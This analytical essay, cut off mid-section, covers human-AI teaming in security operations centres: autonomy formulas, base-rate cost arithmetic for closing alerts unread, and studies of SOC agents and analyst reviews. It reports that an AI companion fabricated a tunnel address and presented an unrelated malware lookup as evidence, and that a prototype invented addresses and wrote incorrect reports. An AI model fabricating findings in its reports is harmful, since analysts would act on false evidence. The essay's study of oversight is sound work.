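Risk does enter the scheme that Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*. It has five levels of autonomy. At level 0 analysts do everything, at level 1 the AI advises, at level 2 it acts after approval, at level 3 it acts alone except in unusual cases, and at level 4 people only audit it and set policy. A formula gives the autonomy A that suits a task:

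A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

Here C is the task's complexity, R its risk and T the analysts' trust in the AI, all between 0 and 1, while λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Trust is a weighted average of the AI's explainability, past performance and certainty. In the framework's examples, autonomy is 0.8 to 1 for blocking a known malicious address, 0.4 to 0.7 for classifying phishing emails with human review, and 0.1 to 0.3 for investigating an attack on a previously unknown flaw.

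Those examples are sensible, but the formula can give alarming results. Mohsin and colleagues give no values for the weights, but if each is 0.5, a simple task (C = 0.2) with the greatest possible risk (R = 1) and a well-trusted AI (T = 0.9) gets an autonomy of 0.94, which is level 4. At full trust, risk has no effect on the result. An AI could also gain autonomy by explaining itself more fluently, even if it made no fewer mistakes. And a single number per task cannot distinguish a machine that gathers all the information but leaves every decision to the analyst from one that does half of each. The formula is safer to use as a reminder of what to consider than as a calculation.

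Neither team tested its scheme in a working SOC. Yaich and colleagues drew their functions from SOC practice in several industries and had experts review the list, but left prototypes and operational trials to future work. Mohsin and colleagues used a simulated port, in which four attackers tried to disrupt depth sensors, a conveyor belt and driverless trains while ten defenders worked with CyberAlly, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT models. They report that false positives fell from 70 to 35 per cent, investigations from three hours to one, and response times from eight hours to 90 minutes. The paper describes no team that faced the same attacks without CyberAlly, so practice could explain some of the gain. The exercise, in which at least 30 per cent of the alerts were real, is also very different from a SOC where almost none are.

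In that exercise, CyberAlly generally needed approval for major actions, but it archived alerts it classified as benign without review. The AI alone therefore decided which alerts nobody would look at, including any attacks it had misclassified. Whether that is acceptable is mostly a quantitative question.

### Ten thousand alerts and ten attacks

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 come from attacks. Its AI aid has a sensitivity of 95 per cent, which means that it flags 95 per cent of the attack alerts. It also has a specificity of 95 per cent, so it correctly closes 95 per cent of the harmless ones. On an average day the result is:

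| | From attacks | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | 499.5 | 509 |
| Closed | 0.5 | 9,490.5 | 9,491 |

Only about one flag in 54 is right, which is the problem Axelsson described for intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Axelsson imagined a small network that logs a million records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, about 66 per cent of its alarms would be right. If it caught only 70 per cent of the intrusions, with the same false alarm rate, 58 per cent would still be right. But if it caught every intrusion and flagged one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2 per cent would be right. The false alarm rate therefore matters far more than the detection rate to anyone reading the alarms.

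Axelsson assumed that a security officer would tolerate half the alarms being false, but noted that research in power stations and other plants suggested even this was too optimistic. In the example of 10,000 alerts, the aid would need a specificity of about 99.9 per cent for half its flags to be correct.

The closed alerts look much better, since all but about one in 19,000 are harmless. Axelsson called this the base-rate fallacy "in reverse" and saw no cause for concern. But that rate still means an attack alert is closed every two days, or about 180 a year. Whether a SOC can accept that depends on how much harm each mistaken closure causes.

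### When it pays to close alerts unread

A missed attack and an unnecessary investigation are very unequal mistakes, as *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) stresses, so a count of errors is not enough. Let q be the chance that a closed alert came from an attack, M the average cost of missing such an alert, and R the cost of having an analyst review it. Closing the alert unread has an expected cost of q × M. Reviewing it costs R, assuming for now that the review always finds the attack. So closing the alert unread is cheaper when

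q × M < R, or equivalently M < R/q.

The share of closed alerts that are attacks is q = b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)], where b is the base rate, d is the share of attack alerts flagged, and f is the share of harmless alerts flagged. In the example, q is 0.5 divided by 9,491. If a review takes ten minutes at $60 an hour, it costs $10 and breaks even when a missed attack costs about $190,000. Reviewing all 9,491 alerts closed each day would cost about $95,000 and find half an attack on average, which gives the same break-even figure.

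M is usually much less than the cost of a breach, because many attacks fail and one that succeeds may set off other alerts that the aid does flag. If one missed attack alert in 50 leads to a breach costing $5 million, M is $100,000 and the SOC should close the alerts unread. If one in 20 does, M is $250,000 and the SOC should review them.

Reviewers also miss attacks. *SIR-Bench*, described below, puts experienced analysts' detection rate at 85 to 90 per cent under time pressure. At those rates, a review is worth less, so the break-even rises to between $211,000 and $223,000. Reviewers would probably do worse on this pile, because it contains the attacks that the aid found hardest and only about one in 19,000 alerts is an attack.

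There may not be enough analysts to review every flagged alert. Nine people working eight hours each can do 432 ten-minute reviews a day, which is fewer than the number of flags. If they spent those hours on flagged alerts, they would see about eight of the ten attacks each day, compared with fewer than one if they picked alerts at random without the aid. This is a strong argument for letting the machine close alerts, because the realistic alternative is that nobody reads most of them. *CORTEX* describes an existing system called AACT, which imitates analysts' past actions to close benign alerts automatically, and lists it among systems reported to reduce work and miss few attacks. However, a system that learns from analysts can also learn their mistakes.

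The same test should apply when a SOC narrows a detection rule to reduce alerts. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) points out that triage deals with the alerts a rule produces, while narrowing permanently changes the rule. A new exclusion in effect closes all future alerts of that kind unread and leaves no tickets to check.

### How the answer moves

The break-even figure depends heavily on the base rate, and on how many attack alerts the aid misses. With the $10 review and a specificity of 95 per cent throughout, it moves as follows:

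| Attacks per 10,000 alerts | Sensitivity | Break-even cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | $1.9 million |
| 10 | 95% | $190,000 |
| 100 | 95% | $18,800 |
| 10 | 90% | $95,000 |
| 10 | 50% | $19,000 |

When attacks are rarer, a flagged alert is less likely to be a real attack, but a closed alert is more likely to be harmless. A threshold that a SOC calculated in a quiet month could be badly wrong during a campaign against it. Lowering specificity from 95 to 90 per cent nearly doubles the number of flags but only reduces the break-even from $190,000 to $180,000.

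A low q also does not prove that an aid is good, because q can be low simply because attacks are rare. With ten attacks in 10,000 alerts, a SOC that closed every alert without looking would have a break-even of $10,000. The aid raises that 19-fold. If a vendor advertises that "99.99 per cent of closed alerts were harmless", the figure may reflect how few of the customer's alerts are attacks more than how well the product works.

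*SIR-Bench* (2026) tested a real agent on 475 attacks and 319 false alarms. The agent detected 97.1 per cent of the attacks but correctly rejected only 73.4 per cent of the false alarms, whereas the imaginary aid had an error rate of 5 per cent on both. About 84 per cent of the cases the agent flagged were real attacks. If it performed equally well on the example SOC's 10,000 daily alerts, it would flag about 2,670 a day, and fewer than one in 250 of those would be real attacks. The break-even cost of a missed attack, below which closing the other alerts unread saves money, would rise to about $253,000. The agent would therefore be safer than the imaginary aid at closing alerts, but it would leave analysts with five times as many to read.

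The agent's error rate also varied by type of case. It missed 0.7 per cent of brute-force attacks, in which intruders try many passwords, and 6 per cent of cases involving misconfiguration. With ten attacks in 10,000 alerts for each type, the break-even cost of a miss would be roughly $870,000 for brute-force attacks and $138,000 for misconfiguration. If a miss costs $200,000 in both, the SOC should let the agent close brute-force alerts and have an analyst review misconfiguration alerts.

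### Errors that cluster on new attacks

An aid's sensitivity is an average over the attacks in its test, and future attacks may be different. Axelsson discussed a large evaluation of detectors for DARPA, the American military research agency, in which detection rates fell sharply on previously unknown attacks. He also pointed out that a seller cannot keep detection signatures secret from intruders, who will vary their methods to evade them. An attacker who can buy the same AI aid can search it for weaknesses, so the attacks it misses may be ones designed to evade it.

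Suppose the aid in the example catches all nine familiar attacks each day but only half of the attacks of a new kind, of which there is one a day. Its sensitivity is still 95 per cent, and it still closes half an attack a day. Suppose also that the SOC knows the new attack will be among 200 alerts about unfamiliar activity. The aid closes about 190 of those, including all the attacks it misses. Reviewing the 190 costs $1,900 a day and finds half an attack, so the break-even is only $3,800. Reviewing the alerts it closes among the other 9,800 would find no attacks. The SOC should therefore have analysts read the unfamiliar alerts and let the machine close the familiar ones. It could not work out this division from the single threshold of $190,000. New attacks may also cost more than average when missed, because other tools are less likely to catch them.

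Unfamiliar cases are hard to recognise because a new attack may look exactly like routine activity. Reasonable signs that a case is unfamiliar include a detection rule added in the past month, a type of device that rarely appears in the aid's data, and a combination of events with no match in old tickets.

Benchmarks can conceal this clustering. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai and colleagues gave agents 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack. Agents of five common designs each missed at least 40.4 per cent of the attack alerts. A miss rate that high would push the example's break-even under $25,000, however few harmless alerts the agent flagged. The researchers' own design, AIDA, missed 3.1 per cent.

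That is a large improvement over the other agents, but 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two web-server rules, and neither rule produced any harmless alerts in the sample. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8 per cent of the attack alerts with no false positives, slightly better than AIDA. Only two of the 225 involved privilege escalation, where an intruder gains greater powers on a machine. AIDA missed about seven alerts, and its average would be the same whether or not those included both privilege-escalation alerts. A team should ask for results on each kind of attack and distrust any percentage based on only two cases.

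### Reversibility, speed and missing facts

The calculation assigns every mistake a fixed cost, but the actual harm depends on whether anyone notices the mistake and can undo it. Analysts in the port exercise reversed some of CyberAlly's unintended blocks. A wrongly locked account is just as easy to restore, and the locked-out employee will complain. Nobody complains about a wrongly closed alert, so although reopening a ticket is easy, the mistake may go unnoticed until the damage appears. By then the SOC may have deleted the logs. Closing an alert can therefore be less reversible than it looks, while some apparently drastic actions are more reversible than they look. But CyberAlly also isolated the controllers of a driverless train, which on a real railway could cause irreversible harm.

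Whether the machine should act alone or wait for an analyst depends partly on how fast harm grows. Suppose the machine estimates a 60 per cent chance that a laptop is running ransomware, which encrypts files and spreads. Waiting half an hour for approval would add $5,000 of damage if the laptop is infected, and disconnecting it would cost $200 if it is not. The expected cost is $3,000 for waiting and $80 for acting at once, so the machine should disconnect the laptop despite the 40 per cent chance of being wrong. In the night-time break-in at the NCSA, an analyst's approval might have come too late to stop the download.

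When harm grows slowly, it may be better to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses "waiting-time policies" for responding to alarms when intruders are rare, because acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. A single odd login to an account with few privileges might justify waiting for a second sign, but one to an administrator's account probably would not.

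Finally, the deciding fact may not be in any system the machine can read. Yaich and colleagues use the term "unknown knowns" for facts that someone in the organisation knows but the SOC cannot get in time, such as an unwritten backup schedule. The measured sensitivity may not reflect this problem, because a test normally includes only recorded evidence.

Agents can handle missing information badly. Tsegai and colleagues found that four of five common agent designs dismissed at least 88 per cent of attack alerts when their searches returned no records. But an empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong hour or the wrong log. Four of the designs also retrieved fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, even though no one may check a dismissed alert again. Asking an agent to review its own work made its decisions worse. One design corrected 16 wrong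 decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong ones.

AIDA divides the work on each alert among four agents. One plans the searches, another runs them, and the first then proposes a verdict. A third agent challenges the proposal without sharing the first agent's chain of reasoning, and a fourth judges between them. The judge requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it, and can order another round of searches. AIDA sent 18.4 per cent of alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5 to 14.0 per cent for the other designs. Most of that extra work was justified, because 18 per cent of the alerts in the sample came from attacks.

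A SOC can apply the same principle without four agents by letting the machine close an alert only when it has found a fact that explains the activity, such as a scheduled scan listed in the asset database. A search that finds nothing is not enough. A flight in the company's travel system might explain the finance manager's login, if the machine has access to that system and the sign-in matches the trip. Otherwise, an analyst has to phone her on a number that did not come from the suspicious account.

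## Designing what the aid shows and how analysts can shape it

If a SOC has a machine gather the evidence on the finance manager's login and an analyst judge it, someone still has to design what the analyst sees. The same records can appear as a verdict, a list of facts on each side, or a finished ticket that needs only a signature. The choice affects how long the analyst takes and which of the machine's mistakes the analyst can catch.

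### Four ways to present the same login

| What the aid shows | What the analyst reads |
|---|---|
| A verdict | The login is malicious, with 80 per cent confidence |
| A verdict with reasons | The login is malicious, because the manager has never used this country or this device |
| Evidence for and against each reading | For a stolen account: a new country and a new device. For a business trip: a flight to that country the day before |
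| A draft ticket with its sources | A full report with a proposed verdict and action, and the sign-in record and flight booking attached |

A bare verdict is the fastest to read, but the analyst can check it only by repeating the investigation. The second version adds reasons the analyst can test, but these usually support only the verdict, so it leaves out the flight, the fact most likely to overturn the verdict. The third version includes the flight but leaves the analyst to weigh the evidence, which takes time. The fourth saves the most work because it drafts the report the analyst would otherwise have to write, but an analyst in a hurry can sign it unread. A designer can also combine these forms, for instance by giving each draft a section of evidence against its verdict.

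### Evidence without a verdict

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposed the third form as a general approach called "evaluative AI". Miller describes two imaginary friends, Bluster, who always announces an answer and then defends it, and Prudence, who asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it. Most decision aids resemble Bluster, and Miller argues that their recommendations make people fixate on one option. Studies suggest that experts first think of a few likely explanations and then look for evidence on each. An aid like Prudence would support that search.

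At one of Miller's talks, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, but their preferences are weak evidence of which friend leads to better decisions. Miller also cites experiments in which participants least liked the designs that best reduced over-reliance.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, ran a controlled test in which members of the public judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw an AI's prediction and the evidence behind it. A second saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without a prediction. The third group judged most accurately and over-relied on the AI less than the group that saw predictions. However, its answers also differed slightly more often from the AI's predictions when those were correct, which is a drawback of withholding them.

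The researchers calculated the strength of each piece of evidence with a formula called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a fact x, it is

woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)].

A positive weight supports the hypothesis h, and a negative one counts against it. If the facts are independent, their weights can be summed. Adding this sum to the logarithm of the prior odds, which reflect how common h is, gives the logarithm of the final odds.

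In a SOC, leaving out the prior odds would be a serious mistake. Suppose an unfamiliar device appears in 80 per cent of logins by thieves and in 4 per cent of the legitimate logins that trigger this alert. The ratio is 20, which strongly favours theft. But if only one such alert in 1,000 is a theft, the unfamiliar device raises the odds of theft from 1:999 to 20:999, and the login is still about 98 per cent likely to be legitimate. A screen that showed only the weights would make the case look far worse than it is. The house-price participants did not face this problem, because the researchers made the three price bands equally common in their data. Adding the weights can also count one fact twice, as when two reputation services copy the same threat feed.

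Participants who saw evidence on every price relied more on that evidence and less on their own background knowledge. This may help a member of the public price a house, but it should worry SOC designers, because an analyst's background knowledge often settles the case and a neat display of evidence might distract from it.

Miller recommends evaluative AI for decisions with medium or high stakes that come up rarely and leave time to explore. Most triage is frequent and hurried, so the approach fits best where an analyst already expects to spend time, such as on an escalated case or the few hundred unfamiliar alerts that a SOC sets aside for people. The method is also unfinished. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose building it on formal models of argument, in which several AI models could debate the competing hypotheses, but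 they describe this as a long-term research agenda. The AIDA agents already do something similar when one challenges another's proposed verdict, but AIDA ends the argument with a ruling, whereas an evaluative aid would show the argument to the analyst.

### ContextBuddy and the choice of what to leave out

Before an aid can weigh the evidence, somebody has to choose which facts to display. One public collection of network traffic has 83 usable fields for every connection, far more than anyone can read for each alert. Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBuddy*, built an assistant that learns this choice from earlier investigations. (Singh also led the eSentire study.)

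ContextBuddy learned to imitate simulated analysts because its developers had no large record of real analysts at work. The simulated analysts were programs that received an alert, requested groups of fields such as packet counts or payload data, and then classified the traffic. They earned rewards for correct and confident answers and lost points for repeating a request. The method that worked best trained two networks against each other, one to copy the analysts' requests and the other to distinguish the copies from the originals. When ContextBuddy advised the simulated analysts on new alerts, their F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, rose by 2.5 per cent on one dataset and 9 per cent on another.

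Thirteen people then used it, only one of whom had worked with an intrusion detection system before. Each participant classified four alerts under each of three conditions.

| | All fields | ContextBuddy's selection | Selection, with the option to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Mean time per alert | 187 seconds | 142 seconds | 183 seconds |

The first two columns differ by 11 answers out of 52. Seven of those 11 came from one type of case, harmless traffic that the underlying classifier had mistaken for an attack. Nobody got this case right with all the fields shown, but seven of the 13 people did with the selection. The result therefore depends heavily on one difficult alert per person. The participants also had no established way of reading the fields, whereas an experienced analyst might already ignore most of them.

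The study also doesn't show that evidence works better than a verdict, because it had no recommendation to compare the evidence with. ContextBuddy displayed how each field counted for or against every class and never recommended one. Its evidence consisted of SHAP values, which measure how much each field moved the classifier's answer. These values are evidence about the classifier, so if it has learned something false about the network, they will reproduce the error.

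More control is not necessarily better. The last column shows that participants who could add fields did no better than those who saw everything. But they always did this condition last, when they may have been tired, and always with the same four alerts. Singh and colleagues suggest that choosing fields may require more expertise than these participants had.

### A companion built inside a working SOC

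Banstola and colleagues describe an aid in daily use in much more detail. Over 14 months, two doctoral students worked shifts as tier 1 analysts at their university's SOC and kept notes on what slowed the work down. They spent only a small part of their time judging alerts and most of it copying details by hand between tools. The students built an agent, the SOC AI Companion, to transfer those details and draft the ticket.

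For an alert about a suspicious outside address, the Companion looks up the address's reputation and searches the SIEM for the internal address that contacted it. It then finds which device was using that internal address at the time and who owns the device. Each search depends on the previous result. All its tools are read-only, so a run that goes wrong can waste time but cannot close a ticket, block an address or disable an account. The Companion runs on a computer inside the SOC, mostly with GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open-weight model. A stronger model might have avoided some of the mistakes described below.

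During the last four months, the SOC's more experienced analysts could use the Companion whenever they wished. The researchers analysed 108 tickets from 29 April to 31 July 2026 on which six of these analysts had used it. Three of the six handled 100 of those tickets. For each ticket, the researchers compared the Companion's draft with the report the analyst filed.

Analysts mostly either kept a draft nearly whole or wrote their own report. At least 95 per cent of the draft's wording survived on 59 tickets, and less than 75 per cent on 28, by a measure that ignores word order. Even a report written from scratch scores about 50 per cent on this measure, because it has to include the same addresses and devices.

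The Companion probably saved time, though nobody knows how much. One analyst's median was 7.6 minutes per ticket, against an estimate of 15 minutes by hand. Another's was 9.9 minutes, against an estimate of 10 to 20. The third took 20.6 minutes, having estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. Banstola and colleagues put the saving at 30 to 50 per cent, but that range is based on the analysts' own estimates. The measured times, though, include interruptions, so they overstate how long the work took.

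### Screenshots and the cost of checking

The Companion had almost no users in its first month. It reported each tool's results as text, which analysts would not accept even when it was correct. One insisted on querying every tool again. On 28 May the researchers added a feature that opens the relevant web page during each lookup and attaches a screenshot to the draft. In the last four weeks of the recorded period, analysts used the Companion on 48 per cent of the SOC's tickets. They kept at least some of the screenshots on 90 per cent of the tickets that followed the change.

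Banstola and colleagues conclude that adoption depends on how easily an analyst can confirm a claim without redoing the work. The arithmetic supports them. Let m be the time an analyst needs to do a ticket by hand, v the time needed to check a draft, and r the chance that the draft turns out to be useless. The aid saves time only if v + rm is less than m, or

v < (1 − r)m.

Analysts discarded the draft's text on 10 of the 108 tickets, so the discard rate, r, was about 9 per cent. If a manual ticket takes 15 minutes, a draft saves time on average as long as checking it takes less than about 13 and a half minutes. An analyst who has to query every tool again uses nearly all of that time.

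The before-and-after comparison is weak, however. Only three tickets came before the screenshots, and in the following weeks analysts also gained practice, wrote their own instructions and received a better default layout. Convenience may also explain the rise. Analysts at this SOC always attached screenshots to their reports, and the early drafts lacked them. Some analysts may have come back because the Companion now did the clipping and pasting for them, whether or not they trusted it more.

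A screenshot is also weaker evidence than it seems. The model could only write text, so it could not forge an image, but it could look up the wrong thing. In one case, a computer had contacted a harmless website that shows visitors their own internet address. The detection rule covers such sites because password-stealing malware also uses them, and the alert linked to a page about one malware file as background. The Companion reported that file as if it were on the computer, although it had found no matching activity there. It then looked the file up on VirusTotal, which checks files against many antivirus programs. A screenshot of that result would be authentic but unrelated to the computer.

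Experiments on fact-checking suggest that people open evidence when it is close at hand. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren (2026) asked non-experts to assess claims and an AI's predictions about them, with the underlying documents easily available. Participants consistently used the documents, but less often when the AI also explained itself in ordinary prose. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which seems to describe the same experiment, reports that 64 per cent of the 208 participants opened both documents for every claim and only three never opened any. Participants still agreed with the AI's wrong predictions about 36 per cent of the time. Some would have made those mistakes without any AI, but opening the evidence did not guarantee a right answer. If Warren's result carries over to a SOC, a designer should put the log entry above the explanation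 and keep the explanation short.

### What analysts kept and what they changed

Analysts reused at least part of the draft text on 98 of the 108 tickets (91 per cent), but they agreed with the verdict on 72 (67 per cent) and kept the recommendation on 74 (69 per cent). On the other 34, they deleted the recommended action and filed the ticket without one, usually leaving the investigation above it almost unchanged.

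The averages hide a sharp split, which appears when the study's counts are laid out by verdict.

| Companion's verdict | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

Analysts accepted all 38 benign verdicts but only 34 of the other 70. They also kept just over half of the recommendations on those 70 tickets; benign drafts contain no recommendations. The overall agreement of 67 per cent therefore combines complete agreement on benign verdicts with frequent disagreement on the rest. Nearly every change made the ticket less serious, and analysts raised the verdict only twice.

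Of the seven malicious verdicts that analysts reversed outright, Banstola and colleagues consider only the malware-file case a clear error and the other six matters of judgement. In four of those six, the firewall had already blocked incoming traffic that matched a known attack pattern and came from an address with a clean reputation at a large cloud provider. The Companion labelled this traffic malicious because somebody had sent it, while the analysts labelled it benign because it never arrived. A team could resolve such cases by defining its labels, for example by adding a category for failed attacks, but not by improving the model.

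### Fifteen tunnel alerts

One detection rule produced 15 of the 26 tickets that the Companion marked as uncertain and the analysts closed as benign. The rule flags traffic to addresses made of four common words joined by hyphens and ending in trycloudflare.com. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, provides these addresses through a service that creates a "tunnel" that lets outsiders reach a program on a private computer. A student might use a tunnel to show a friend a class project, but an intruder might use one to control a hacked machine. The SOC's alert included the name of a hacking group that uses tunnels this way.

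The Companion could look up the addresses, the device and the owner, but none of this showed what the tunnel was for. The analysts knew that students at this university often set up tunnels, so they closed the tickets. Banstola and colleagues describe the missing fact as a base rate that existed only in the analysts' heads. The Companion had the evidence but not the prior odds, so "uncertain" was a sensible answer.

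It is less clear that "benign" was right every time. An analyst's sense that tunnels are usually harmless comes from earlier tickets, and if nobody asked the owners of those devices, the earlier verdicts rested on the same assumption. One analyst at the SOC did not treat the service as harmless and told the Companion to change its report to recommend blocking it.

A team could give the aid this knowledge by adding an instruction that tunnels from devices registered to students are benign. An instruction covering all tunnels would clear the queue, but it would also cover a tunnel from the payroll server. The narrower instruction would include the number of owners who had confirmed what they were doing and the date of the last check. The aid could then show the analyst something like "student laptop; 20 of 20 owners contacted this year confirmed their tunnels". The analyst would still decide,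 and a new colleague would no longer need to learn about the tunnels by word of mouth.

The same rule produced the Companion's one clear fabrication. The Companion named a tunnel address as suspicious. The address followed the right four-word pattern but appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. In the draft, it looked the same as a real finding, and an analyst discovered it was made up only by asking where it had come from. If the draft had linked every address to the search that returned it, this one would have had no link.

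### The mistakes nobody could have seen

Banstola and colleagues argue that analysts who catch a fabrication and overturn verdicts are not trusting the aid blindly. But counting corrections captures only the errors that analysts noticed. If the Companion called an attack benign and the analyst agreed, the missed attack would raise the agreement rate. Analysts agreed with the verdict in all 38 benign drafts, and no independent person checked any of them.

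All 38 may have been right, since harmless alerts are common. But even if an outside expert had re-examined them and found no attacks, the true share of attacks among such tickets could still be as high as 8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A SOC that wants to know whether its aid hides attacks needs a much larger sample, reviewed by someone who has not seen the draft.

The tickets were not a random sample either. Analysts chose which alerts to give the Companion, and may have avoided those they expected it to handle badly. They were also experienced and knew the tool was an experiment without official approval, which probably made them careful. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that this could change once managers endorse such a tool. By the end, one of the heaviest users said they did not work tickets without the Companion.

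### How analysts can teach an aid

Analysts rarely corrected the Companion in conversation, although the researchers had expected them to. On 91 of the 108 tickets, the analyst started the investigation and sent no further message. Instead, analysts edited the Companion's standing instructions (the system prompt), which set the order of the searches, the conditions for abandoning a line of inquiry, and the layout of the report. Each analyst could save several versions of the prompt and switch between them.

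Analysts reused more of a draft when it followed their own prompt. Median reuse was 98 per cent on the 55 tickets with an analyst's own prompt and 70 per cent on the 38 with the original default prompt. The researchers' revised default, used on 15 tickets, reached 94 per cent even though it changed only the layout, so analysts may have done much of their early rewriting to fix the format. The comparison is also not a fair test of the prompts. The analysts who wrote their own were presumably the keenest users, and a draft in an analyst's preferred layout will match the final report more closely even if the analysis is no better.

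Editing a prompt is one of several ways to teach an aid, and they differ most in what happens when the lesson is wrong.

| Method | What the analyst provides | How far a mistake spreads | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat message | A fact or correction | One ticket | Start the ticket again |
| Saved prompt | Standing instructions | Every ticket that uses the prompt | Restore an earlier version |
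| Shared documents | Procedures, searches and local facts | Every ticket for which the aid retrieves them | Correct the document |
| Retraining | Labels or corrected reports | Possibly every ticket, in ways that are hard to trace | Restore the old model, or remove the bad examples and retrain |

AI-squared, which MIT researchers presented in 2016, is an early example of retraining. A model picked out unusual events, analysts labelled them as attacks or harmless, and the model trained again on the labels. This makes good use of analysts' limited attention, since they review only the events the model ranks as most unusual. But they never see an attack that resembles ordinary traffic, so they can't label it to correct the model.

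Albanese, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming*, want to teach a language model the way a SOC teaches a new colleague. In their plan for "co-teaming", the model works beside analysts as an apprentice and later trains on transcripts of their conversations. Analysts know many things they never think to say, so a researcher in the SOC also takes notes on what the transcripts leave out. The researcher reviews each conversation and removes misleading ones before training.

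So far this is mostly a plan. The team tried a prototype on ten real tickets, and it found relevant threat intelligence for eight. On the other two, the model invented addresses, file fingerprints or domain names, sent them to the lookup tools and wrote incorrect reports. The prototype did not learn from corrections, so the test does not show whether an apprentice of this kind improves. Albanese and colleagues also suggest that their approach would have helped Sony Pictures anticipate the 2014 attack on its network, but that claim is easier to make now that the attack's warning signs are well known.

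Two papers at WOSOC, a workshop on SOC operations, described simpler methods in February 2026. In the first, *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou tested an early version of the Companion themselves on eight tickets, doing each once by hand and once with the agent. The agent cut the total time by 36 per cent. The saving was 56 per cent when the manual attempt came first but only 4 per cent when the agent came first, because whoever does a ticket a second time already knows the answer.

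In one of the paper's cases, a short correction from an analyst changed the agent's verdict. An alert warned of a possible SQL injection, an attack that smuggles database commands into a web request. The agent called it malicious because the rule had matched and VirusTotal had flagged the source. The analyst told it to read the actual traffic. It then found that the request was for an ordinary image with "Reverse(1)" in its filename, which had triggered a rule that looks for the database function REVERSE. The published prompt tells the agent to inspect such traffic and avoid over-relying on VirusTotal. The paper does not say whether the researchers added this instruction after the mistake, which would have made the correction permanent, or whether it was already there and the agent had ignored it.

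The other paper, *Non-Disruptive Disruption* by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, deals with knowledge that nobody has written down. The researchers spent six months in a company's SOC, where analysts struggled to write log searches in the security vendor's query language. The vendor offered an AI tool for this, but it had no access to the company's internal information, so the researchers built another that retrieves documents containing the analysts' own searches and investigation steps. Somebody had to write those documents first. Analysts were happy to talk about their methods, but the writing stalled until the SOC's director made it a priority. Once the analysts saw the results, they asked for a way to add details from each alert. A month after the researchers left, two of three analysts said they still used the tools. A team that plans such an aid should budget time for writing the documents,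 because that work competes with handling alerts.

### When the aid learns a mistake

Albanese and colleagues recognise that an aid taught by analysts might reinforce or amplify the analysts' biases, but they leave the problem to future research. The university SOC's records show several ways the aid could do this.

An analyst may teach the aid a rule that is too broad. One analyst told the Companion that everything ending in the university's own domain was not malicious. This is natural to say about a routine ticket, but as a standing instruction it would lead the Companion to dismiss any attacker who had taken over one of the university's machines. Personal prompts carry a similar risk, because analysts can use them to set when the aid stops looking. Some analysts skip the remaining checks once they see a harmless explanation, such as a software update. An aid with the same habit would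 apply it to every ticket, without an analyst's sense that something is off.

An aid can also end up being trained on its own output. On 35 of the 108 tickets, the analyst filed the Companion's text essentially word for word. If the team later trained a model on the filed reports, it would be treating those drafts as human judgement. Any error that an analyst had missed would be labelled correct, and the next model would be more likely to repeat it. On 26 tickets, analysts deleted the Companion's statement of uncertainty and closed the case as benign, so a model trained on the results would also learn to sound sure. The analysts whom Moosmann and colleagues tested could explain only 22 of their 60 correct verdicts, so a model trained on tickets might learn poor reasons for sound conclusions.

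ContextBuddy's results do not reduce this concern. Its simulated analysts received the correct answer after every training alert, so the behaviour it copied had already improved through feedback, but real analysts seldom find out that an alert they closed was an attack.

None of these studies measured how often an aid picks up such errors, so the size of the risk is unknown, but some precautions take little effort. A team can record whether each verdict came before or after the analyst saw the draft, and train only on verdicts that came before or that a second person has checked. It can give every local rule an owner, a scope and an expiry date, so that the note about student tunnels lapses unless somebody confirms it. It can also keep a few dozen past attacks, including some that an analyst would be tempted to close early, and run the aid on them after every change to a prompt, a document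 or the model. If the aid stops catching one of them right after somebody adds a rule about the university's domain, the team knows which rule to remove.

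## Testing whether analyst and AI together do better

Rerunning an aid on a few dozen past attacks can show that a change has made it worse, but not whether analysts decide better with the aid than without it, or whether their review still improves on what the aid would decide alone. Answering both questions requires testing the analyst alone, the AI alone and the two together. Most studies of security work don't test the AI alone, although the choice between an aid and full automation depends on that result.

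### How a careful reviewer can make a good AI worse

Suppose an AI gives the right verdict on 900 of 1,000 alerts. An analyst reviews them all, accepts 95 per cent of the right verdicts and corrects 30 per cent of the wrong ones. The analyst therefore changes 45 right verdicts to wrong and 30 wrong verdicts to right, so the pair gets 885 right, or 88.5 per cent. If the same analyst would get 800 right without help, a study with no AI-alone condition would show a gain of 8.5 percentage points. It would not show that the AI alone got 15 more right than the pair.

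In general, let a be the share of alerts the AI gets right, k the share of its right verdicts that the analyst accepts, and c the share of its wrong verdicts that the analyst catches. If there are only two possible verdicts, so that rejecting a wrong one always gives the right one, the pair's accuracy is

ak + (1 − a)c.

This is higher than a only when c is greater than a(1 − k)/(1 − a). In the example, the analyst would have to catch more than 45 per cent of the errors. The requirement rises steeply as the AI improves:

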